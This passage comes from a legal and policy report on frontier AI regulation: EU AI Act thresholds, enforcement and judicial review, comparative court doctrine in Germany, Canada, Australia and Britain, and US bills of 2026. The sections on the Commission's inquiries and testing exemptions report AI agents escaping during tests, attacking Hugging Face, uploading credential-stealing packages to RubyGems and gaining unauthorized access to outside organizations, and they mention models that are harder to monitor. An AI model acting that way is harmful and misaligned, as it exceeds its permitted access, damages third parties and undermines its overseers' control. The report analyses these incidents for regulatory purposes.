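The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. For example, it could designate a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations because of its test results or its reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

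A scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may meet the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts with renewable two-year terms, no more than three from any one country. Most are academics. Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, is a member.

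The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under a power granted by the legislature. The act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either chamber can have extended by another three. Either chamber can also revoke the power at any time. Legislators thus keep control without having to pass a new law whenever the technology changes. The Commission may also add benchmarks. American presidents lacked that freedom when Congress required them to use a failing measure of computer speed.

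### The code and the guidelines

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied that detail in a Code of Practice, published in 2025, after consulting companies and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. As Maldonado notes, the code concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Each signatory writes its own framework, and the AI Office judges whether it is good enough. The framework includes the level at which the signatory considers a risk unacceptable, so the developer makes the first proposal on this question of value.

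Legislators reduced the code's legal status in July 2026. Previously, the Commission could have given a code general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that power, and the Commission now only publishes its view of whether a code is adequate. Under the regulation, codes also create no "presumption of conformity", so a developer that follows one can still break the law.

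The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act. They matter most where the text doesn't fit AI models well, as with the duty to report a "serious incident". Legislators wrote that definition for finished AI products before they added rules for models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applies this definition to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the closest fit is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The guidelines close this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

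That reading makes sense, because regulators can hardly manage risks they never hear about, but it doesn't bind the courts. EU judges interpret EU law for themselves and have never followed anything like Chevron deference. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but, according to the Institute for Law & AI, did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some designed to steal passwords and other credentials.

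### The powers since August 2

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model for these tests. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

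The Commission's power to demand access is probably the Act's biggest advantage over the American and British arrangements, under which testers need the developer's consent. To use that power well, officials have to know what to ask for.

The July regulation did not change these powers, the compute threshold or the panel's alerts. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own model, with the right to enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

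### How EU judges review technical findings

If the Commission rejects the argument that a model is an exception, the developer can sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judges suspend it.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to livestock to make them grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had first arisen. The Council banned it anyway, and the court upheld the ban.

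The judges would overturn such a decision only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. They accepted that officials may act before the science is certain, though not on conjecture. Officials may also choose how much risk society should bear, which scientists on a committee had no democratic mandate to do. But officials who reject a committee's advice must give reasons at least as scientifically serious as the advice. If the Commission overrode a formal opinion of its AI panel, a developer could ask the court to apply the same rule.

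*Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005) shows that the review can still be demanding. The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drink cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its power over carton customers to push them to buy Sidel's machines. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed with the lower court that the evidence was too weak.

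The judges said they must check whether evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. Good evidence was especially important because the prediction rested on a long chain of uncertain steps. The Commission had also wrongly refused to consider Tetra's promise not to sell the two products together. EU courts have since applied the judges' test to scientific evidence too.

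A prediction that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals also involves a long chain of steps. The Commission would have to explain how a simulated break-in is relevant to real networks, and it couldn't ignore safeguards the developer had offered. American judges ask for much the same when they review an agency's findings.

Judges can review fines more fully than other decisions. They can generally only uphold or annul an order to withdraw a model, but they can replace a fine with their own figure. In 2022 the General Court recalculated Google's fine over its Android phone software, cutting it from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. Judges have this power because a fine is a punishment, and European human rights law requires that a court be able to fully reconsider a punishment that officials impose. The AI Act gives judges the same power over fines on model developers, and the July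 regulation repeats it for AI products. The power covers only the amount of the fine, so judges would still apply the *Tetra Laval* test when reviewing whether the developer broke the rules.

### Two rulings about counting

No EU court has yet ruled on the AI Act's threshold. The closest precedents concern the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

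The Commission counted more than 83 million visitors for Zalando, an online fashion shop. Zalando answered that only about 30 million should count, because the law covers goods from outside sellers on its site, not those it sells itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025) upheld the Commission's count. It accepted Zalando's view of which sales the law covers, but Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to count everyone. Zalando had based its lower figure on the value of sales, which doesn't show which visitors saw which products.

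An AI developer with poor records could lose in the same way. If it can't separate the computation used for one model from that used for abandoned experiments, the Commission may be able to count all of it. Zalando also argued that the threshold itself was disproportionate, but the judges disagreed because a large marketplace can spread dangerous goods to much of the population. A developer would struggle to persuade a court that the 10^25 threshold is unlawful, particularly since the AI Act lets it argue for an exception. The ruling came in September 2025, more than two years after the Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and few frontier models stay competitive that long. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that the company planned to appeal, partly because the counting method remained unclear.

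A week after the Zalando ruling, Meta and TikTok won a case over the yearly fee that the largest platforms pay for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. The fee depends partly on how many users a platform has, and the Commission had set out its method for estimating users in the individual decisions that charged each company. The General Court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council could have blocked. It annulled the decisions but left them in effect for up to a year while the Commission repeated the procedure.

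The same problem could arise with compute. Suppose a training run takes 8 × 10^24 operations, and generating its training data with another model takes 4 × 10^24 more. The total exceeds the EU's threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the AI Act, they do. But neither recitals nor guidelines can create duties. If a designation depended on a detailed formula that appeared only in the guidelines, the developer could argue that Parliament and the Council should have had the chance to object to it. The parallel isn't exact, because the Digital Services Act expressly called for a delegated act on the fee method. A win for the developer might also be brief, since the Commission could adopt the same formula again in the proper form.

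### Why there is no independent European AI agency

A separate agency with its own director and budget might be better protected from politics than the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but EU law limits which decisions legislators could give such an agency.

The limit on delegation comes from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, objected to the levies they calculated. The Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, which would let somebody else make policy.

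The court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014. Legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, a bet that a share price will fall, when the practice threatened financial stability. Britain challenged the power in court, but the judges upheld it because the law set precise conditions for using it, required ESMA to consult other bodies and made each ban temporary.

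Under these rulings, legislators could probably create an agency that tests models, applies a capability threshold set by another body and suspends a model for a few months in an emergency. They probably couldn't empower it to stop any model whose risk it considers unacceptable. The decision about which risks are unacceptable would have to stay with the Commission or the legislature. Licensed private verifiers would face an even stricter test, since *Meroni* concerned private bodies.

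### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative before these requests.

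By October the hacking incidents were the main subject. Besides the Hugging Face attack, officials were looking into tests in which, according to Anthropic, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office then sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

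On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

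The companies' best defense may be a legal exemption. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, according to text quoted by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive AI. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers them.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a product for its intended purpose. That definition hardly fits an attack on a real website by agents that escaped. The Commission has a better argument based on which models took part. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. From the release date,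 the company owed the Commission a proper assessment of Sol's risks, and officials could ask whether it had made one.

Apollo Research argues for reading the Act more broadly, so that it applies once a company puts an AI system to use, even if only its own staff use it. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the case who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The broader reading would serve the Act's purpose, because agents can do damage before anyone sells them, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption that covers "any" testing before release.

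The companies might also object that the July attack came before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties already applied. EU judges would rule on all these objections without deferring to the AI Office. If the Commission lost, tests of unreleased models would stay largely outside EU law until legislators amended it. California already requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks they find in using their models internally.

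### Expertise and independence

The AI Office can draw on more outside knowledge than most regulators. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and convened the scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models that escape control. But panel members have other jobs, and advice doesn't replace staff who can spend weeks testing a frontier model. Legislators seem to have had similar doubts, because the July regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office and calls for enough permanent technical experts, but it leaves funding to the ordinary budget process.

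Civil society groups and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. To apply the threshold, for example, the Commission relies mainly on developers to report how much computation their models used, and developers have a reason to underreport it.

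Commissioners are better protected from individual governments than CAISI's staff are from the president. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and Parliament can remove them only as a group. But the Commission is a political body that also proposes laws, negotiates with other countries and promotes European industry. It is examining two American companies while seeking a global AI agreement that would need American support. Its AI Office is inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt new technology. Foreign developers may suspect the Commission of favoring European rivals, and European citizens may suspect it of being lenient with American companies to avoid a dispute with the US government.

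Courts can review the Commission's decisions to act against a developer much more easily than its decisions not to act. A developer that receives an order or a fine can challenge it in court, where the Commission must defend its evidence. If the Commission decides to leave a dangerous model alone, EU rules on who may sue will prevent almost everyone the model puts at risk from challenging that decision.

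## How do other legal systems handle technical uncertainty?

EU judges leave technical findings to the Commission but check its evidence closely. Judges elsewhere also hear cases in which a regulator's experts and a company's experts disagree and neither side has made an obvious mistake. German judges tend to accept the regulator's answer if it is plausible. Canadian judges look mainly at how the regulator explained its answer, and Australian judges sometimes decide for themselves which experts are right. None of the leading cases is about AI; they concern other subjects, such as reactors, birds of prey and salmon.

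### Germany: reactors and red kites

German courts normally review officials' decisions more thoroughly than American courts do. Germany's constitution guarantees effective protection by the courts, so judges generally re-examine both the law and the facts behind a decision. Disputes over nuclear power tested the limits of this review.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a reactor only if its operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. A farmer who lived near the planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar sued, and an appeal court doubted that parliament could leave so much undecided. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the wording in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

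In its 1978 Kalkar decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared three phrases that legislators use to set technical standards. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials only have to find out what most practitioners think, but practitioners often lag behind the technology. "State of the art" keeps up better, but officials have more difficulty establishing what it is. The Atomic Energy Act's reference to existing scientific knowledge was the most demanding. If scientists thought a precaution was necessary but engineers couldn't yet build it, officials had to refuse the license.

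In an AI law, the first phrase would let a developer defend a weak safeguard by showing that most of its rivals used the same one. The third might require officials to block a model because nobody yet knew how to make it safe.

The judges thought rigid numerical rules would make reactors less safe because the rules would fall behind the technology. They held that parliament had to decide whether Germany would use nuclear power, but that the executive was better equipped to assess each risk and adjust the precautions. They accepted some residual risk, as long as the permitted probability of an accident fell as the possible harm grew. The standard-of-proof formula for releasing an AI model works the same way. The court also warned parliament that it might have to reconsider its policy if circumstances changed. The builders finished the Kalkar reactor but never ran it.

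The Wyhl case settled how far German judges can review the government's assessments of nuclear risk. In 1977 a court in Freiburg cancelled the construction permit for a reactor planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, because the design had no extra shell to contain a burst pressure vessel. The judges had in effect taken a side in an engineering dispute. An appeal court reversed them, and in December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with the government, upheld that decision. It ruled that the Atomic Energy Act made the executive responsible for investigating and assessing risks, including weighing scientific disagreements. Judges could check that officials had gathered enough information and had not made arbitrary assumptions, but could not substitute their own assessment.

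Nature conservation law did not assign such questions to the executive. Officials refused to let two companies build wind turbines because red kites, a protected bird of prey, would be significantly more likely to fly into them. Ecologists had no generally accepted method for counting the birds or estimating the risk. The lower courts let the officials' assessment stand, and the companies complained that this denied them a proper hearing.

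The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 23 October 2018* (2018) dismissed the complaints. A judge must first examine the matter as far as existing knowledge allows, but doesn't have to commission new research. If experts still have no agreed answer, the judge may accept the agency's assessment as long as the method is tenable and the result plausible. The court reasoned that a judge's guess about an open scientific question is no more likely to be right than the agency's, so substituting the judge's guess would protect nobody.

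Some invented figures show why checking for plausibility can still be worthwhile. Suppose an agency is right in 70 of 100 disputed cases, and a judge who decided them afresh would be right in 60. Letting the judge decide every case would mean ten fewer correct decisions. But a judge who looked only for clear mistakes might correct 15 of the agency's 30 errors and wrongly overturn five of its correct findings, raising the number of correct decisions to 80.

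In Wyhl, the statute gave the executive its freedom, so advances in nuclear science wouldn't remove it. In the red kite case, officials had freedom only because scientific knowledge was incomplete. Once ecologists agree on a method, judges must hold officials to it, and judges decide for themselves whether such agreement exists. The companies lost partly because they hadn't argued this point in the lower courts. Under the same approach, German judges would now give an AI agency considerable freedom in choosing a hacking test, but less as evaluators settled on common methods. What counts as a "significant" increase in risk is partly a value judgment, and the Constitutional Court noted that clarifying such terms is generally a job for judges.

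The court also said that where fundamental rights are at stake, legislators may wait a while for the science to develop, but they can't permanently leave officials and judges without standards. They could, for example, set up an expert body to choose a uniform method. In 2022, nearly four years after the court's warning, parliament wrote distances into the conservation act. For red kites, the act treats a turbine within 500 meters of a nest as a significantly increased risk, and presumes such a risk out to 1,200 meters unless the evidence shows otherwise. These numbers are crude, like a compute threshold, but they spared officials from arguing about method in every case.

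German judges decide technical disputes with little technical help. *Redefining the Terms and Limits of Judicial Review* (2026), a questionnaire that Germany's Federal Administrative Court answered for ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, puts highly technical disputes at about 30% of the cases the court agrees to hear. The court employs no technical staff and rarely appoints an expert. It relies on each side to challenge the other's evidence, much as American judges did in the leaded gasoline case.

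In 2024, judges ruled on a dispute about a floating gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven. An environmental group wanted the operator to keep its pipes clean with ultrasound instead of chlorine. The judges held that ultrasound was not yet an "available technique", because operators around the world used chlorine and nobody had yet installed the ultrasound system on a floating terminal of this kind. Someone who sued to make an AI developer adopt a promising but untried safeguard might lose for the same reason.

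### Canada: the reasons come first

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who were Russian spies. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, except the children of diplomats and other "representatives or employees" of a foreign government. An official decided that the exception covered the children of spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate.

In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should start from the presumption that they review only whether an agency's decision was reasonable, including its interpretation of its own statute. Unlike under Chevron, a judge doesn't first have to find the statute ambiguous. Rose-Ackerman and Tamir point out in *Comparative Administrative Law Is Us* (2023) that the result depends more on the quality of the agency's reasoning than on how vague the statute's wording is.

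Vavilov shows that this test can be demanding. The official's reading was grammatically possible, but she hadn't dealt with strong evidence that the exception was meant for people with diplomatic immunity, which Vavilov's parents never had. The court restored his citizenship. A judge may not repair such a decision by supplying better reasons, and an agency's expertise counts only so far as it appears in the explanation. Judges should attend to decision makers' specialized knowledge "as demonstrated by their reasons", in the passage Daly quotes in *One Year of Vavilov*. An AI agency that announced a threshold without explaining it would gain little in court from employing the best scientists.

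Canadian judges still decide some legal questions for themselves, including constitutional ones and those that matter to the whole legal system. When the legislature has given people a right to appeal to a court, the judge also corrects any legal error but overturns a factual finding only for an obvious mistake that affects the result. Legislators can therefore choose how closely judges check an agency's reading of a statute by including or omitting a right of appeal.

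The drawback is that lawyers argue at length about which kind of review applies. In *A perspective from a jurisdiction without a doctrine of deference*, the Australian law professor Boughey (2023) counts at least three dramatic changes in the Canadian court's approach since 1979.

### Australia: when the judge chooses between experts

A company called Collex wanted to treat more kinds of liquid waste at its plant in Enfield, a suburb of Adelaide. The planning commission needed the local council's consent to approve any "special industry", a category that included projects likely to produce smells offensive to their neighbors. The commission decided that Collex's project wasn't a special industry and approved it with 22 conditions, and the council sued.

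In *Corporation of the City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), the High Court of Australia held that a trial judge was entitled to decide a disputed technical question himself. The judge had heard three experts on odours from a plant, whose estimates ranged from about three offensive episodes a year to about five, and ruled that even this made the plant a special industry. An appeal court thought he should have left "grey areas of uncertainty" to the planners. The High Court disagreed because the plant's classification determined what the commission had power to do, and a body can't have the final say on the limits of its own power.

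The High Court also criticized Chevron, which it feared would tempt officials to choose whichever reading gave the result they wanted. It didn't need to decide the point, because Chevron dealt with the meaning of statutes and this case depended on facts. But as Boughey explains, Australian lawyers generally think Chevron conflicts with their constitution, which reserves the final interpretation of the law for judges.

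Gageler (2015), in *Deference*, distinguishes two meanings of the word: respecting another person's judgment, which Australian courts often do, and accepting another person's authority to decide, which they find more troubling. In *Enfield*, the High Court let a judge who was in doubt about a fact give weight to an agency's view, depending on the agency's field, how its members were chosen, what evidence it had and whether it disclosed its reasoning. CAISI would do poorly on disclosure because White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

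The wording of an Australian statute can determine who settles a technical dispute. Suppose a statute lets a minister block a model "if it can break into a well-defended network". A judge might treat the model's ability as a condition of the minister's power, hear both sides' experts and decide whether the model can do it. If the statute instead says "if the minister is satisfied that it can", the judge would mainly ask whether the minister had understood the law and reached that view rationally. Legislators who want an expert agency to decide should use the "is satisfied" wording.

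### Britain: salmon and economists

British courts also decide questions of law for themselves, with occasional exceptions. In *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), competition officials could investigate a bus merger only if it affected a "substantial part of the United Kingdom". The merger affected an area with about 3% of the country's population. The House of Lords thought the phrase so imprecise that reasonable people could apply it differently, so it let stand the officials' view that the area qualified. Willis (2025), in *A reappraisal of deference to expert regulators*, considers this deference excessive. Willis argues that a regulator uses judgment about the public interest as well as technical knowledge, and that courts should check whether such judgment stays within the law.

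British judges are much more reluctant to interfere on scientific questions. Mr. Mott caught salmon in the Severn estuary with rows of conical baskets, about 600 fish a year by his account. In 2012 the Environment Agency limited him to 30, because a University of Exeter report suggested that his catch threatened salmon returning to the River Wye. He hired a professor from New Zealand who disputed the report. The first judge found flaws in it, did his own calculations and declared the limit irrational.

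The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2016. Langley, in *R. (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency*, explains that judges should be slow to find a regulator's scientific conclusion perverse, especially when it is a prediction. But the agency had not answered all of Mott's criticisms clearly, so the first judge's guesswork was understandable. A regulator must explain its science well enough for a court to tell whether it acted lawfully.

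In *R (on the application of Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), the UK Supreme Court still upheld Mott's claim that the agency could not impose the limit without compensating him. The limit had taken away at least 95% of the benefit of his fishing right, and the agency had barely considered his livelihood. The courts thus left the biology to the agency but made it bear some of the cost of its caution. A similar rule for AI might make officials less eager to block safe models, but the sums could be enormous, and a government might then hesitate to block dangerous ones.

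Judges will intervene over a plain scientific error, but only if the regulator relied on it. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on application of Natural England's nutrient neutrality guidance* quotes the exception to judicial deference for "some conspicuous factual or scientific error". In *Baci Bedfordshire Ltd, R (on the application of) v The Environment Agency*, a company applying to run a waste incinerator had wrongly stated that heavy metals in its ash would not dissolve in water. The court let the permit stand because the Environment Agency had not adopted the mistake. An error in a developer's safety report would therefore not be enough to overturn an approval if the regulator had done its own tests.

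Britain lets experts help decide competition cases. The Competition Appeal Tribunal sits in panels of three, chaired by a judge or senior lawyer, with members who may be economists, accountants or business people. In some appeals the panel can reconsider the merits and replace the regulator's decision with its own. In others, including merger cases, it applies the ordinary rules of judicial review. Legislators thus decide separately who hears a case and how fully they may review the regulator's decision.

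A long dispute over the price of an epilepsy drug shows what such a panel can do. In 2016 the competition authority fined Pfizer £84.2 million for overcharging the health service. A tribunal panel that included an economics professor set the finding aside in 2018, partly because the authority had not properly considered the price of tablets containing the same drug. The authority issued a new decision against Pfizer in 2022. In 2024 the tribunal found errors in that decision too, but concluded for itself that Pfizer had overcharged and fined it about £62 million. An ordinary court would have been unlikely to redo the economics. But the tribunal reached its conclusion, which may still be wrong, twelve years after the price rise.

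An AI tribunal could work the same way, with people who have built tests of AI models' hacking abilities sitting beside a judge. These members would be harder to recruit, because Britain has far fewer independent specialists in frontier models than independent economists.

### South Korea and China: officials set the number

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The National Assembly left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The government can therefore change the threshold after consulting the public, without waiting for legislators to amend the act. Korean courts can refuse to apply a decree that goes beyond the act.

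This is faster than California's procedure, but the act itself fixes cumulative training computation as the measure, and the decree can set only the threshold. The American limits on computer exports had the same flaw. If small models trained with little computation become dangerous, Korean officials could lower the threshold, which would also bring in many harmless models, or ask the Assembly for a new law. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a large developer has more to fear from bad publicity than from the fine.

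China's government relies on administrative approval and technical committees. Under rules from 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. A national standards committee on cybersecurity sets the details, and in 2024 it published requirements that a company could test against. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

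These numbers reflect value judgments about how many mistakes of each kind to accept, and voters had no say in them. They mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, so they are of little use for judging whether a model can attack a power grid. But the committee published its pass marks, so Chinese developers knew more about that test than American developers outside the private briefings know about the White House framework.

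Judges play little part in this in China. A company can't sue directly to strike down a government department's rule. It can sue over a decision in its own case, but the courts answer to the Communist Party and seldom confront a powerful regulator on a sensitive subject. A 2021 law makes the government's decisions final in data reviews on national security grounds. Officials can therefore act quickly, and developers have few ways to expose a bad test.

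### How much of this carries over to the United States?

Australia and Britain show that a country can regulate waste plants, fisheries and medicines without Chevron deference. Boughey finds no sign that Australian legislatures constantly have to repair laws after courts reject an agency's reading. More precise statutes don't seem to be the explanation. Australia's fisheries act lets officials require observers on boats without specifying who pays, which is very close to the gap that led to *Loper Bright*.

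Boughey thinks the more likely explanation is that Australia's government controls the lower house of parliament. Departments help draft nearly all the laws they administer, and if a judge's interpretation proves unworkable, the government can usually change the law fairly quickly. An American president often can't get a bill through Congress, so the same ruling could bind an AI agency to an unworkable interpretation for years. Australia's experience is therefore weak evidence that the United States will manage equally well.

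German courts' deference on scientific questions is also hard to apply in the United States. German judges can leave risk assessment to career officials, many of whom hold their posts for life, although ministers still give them instructions. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American court may be deferring to people the president can dismiss at will, so it would have more reason than a German court to ask whether someone changed the scientists' conclusion before the final decision.

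Australian and British judges keep firm control of the law while leaving the science largely to others. American courts can do the same, so a court that follows *Loper Bright* has no reason to become stricter about test results. The German approach to expert consensus would also fit American law fairly well, since American courts already ask whether an agency ignored contrary evidence and could also ask whether evaluators had agreed on a better test.

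These courts were all slow. Mott's case ended six years after the first limit, and one of the wind turbine companies waited seven years between an appeal court's judgment and the constitutional ruling. Interim orders would therefore matter for frontier models in these countries too. According to the Federal Administrative Court's answers to ACA-Europe, when German judges can't resolve a technical question in time, they weigh the interests of the two sides and try to avoid anything that would make the eventual ruling pointless. If a developer wanted to publish a model's files before trial, this approach would usually favor making it wait.

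## Who would decide under the American bills of 2026?

A judge can order a developer to wait only if some law covers the release. The United States has no federal statute written for that purpose, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a power over exports to restrict two Anthropic models in June. Members of Congress have spent much of 2026 drafting such a statute. Most of their proposals would let an agency block a model and leave the developer to sue. A draft that Anthropic circulated would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

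### Where the proposals stand

Congress had passed none of them by December 5.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had cut it down from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since written a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she is still talking to Obernolte but that he has not formally joined the revised bill.

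Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service for the second date. They have not introduced the bill. It is the only bipartisan bill of the newest three, because Maloy is a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the third, the MONITOR Act, at about the same time.

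In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms, but the senators had published no text by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious bills under consideration in December. Anthropic's draft has no public sponsor. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on October 16.

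The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but someone would still have to decide which systems qualify. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposal, Kennedy's bill or a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote that week.

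The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 and MONITOR will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings once Democrats retake Congress in January. The parties still disagree about whether a new law is needed. At a House hearing on the summer's AI hacks, Democrats signaled that they would push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal officials weren't enforcing existing laws (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

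### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | Covered models | Who tests | Who can block | What must be shown | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations in the July version, a line set by Congress | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | A dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Federal courts, after the order |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary | That release is unacceptably dangerous or, in an emergency, a serious and immediate danger | Federal courts, after the order |
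| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The developer must qualify for approval | Federal courts, after a refusal |
| Senate talks | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | The government | That the model is unsafe; details unsettled | A federal court, if the company sues |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | An appeals court |

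For the first three bills, the last column assumes ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The July version of FRONTIER defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Like California's threshold, this one could miss a dangerous distilled model. The Senate negotiators would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, so someone would have to measure those capabilities before the law applied. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises that SAFE is "built to adapt as the technology changes". After *Loper Bright*, its ability to adapt will depend on how clearly the final text lets an agency change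 the definition.

### Who runs the tests

The sharpest disagreement is over testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developers deployed them, even internally. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law limited to public releases would not have covered the internal model that did most of the damage.

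FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private verifiers. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) describes putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, but a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes could.

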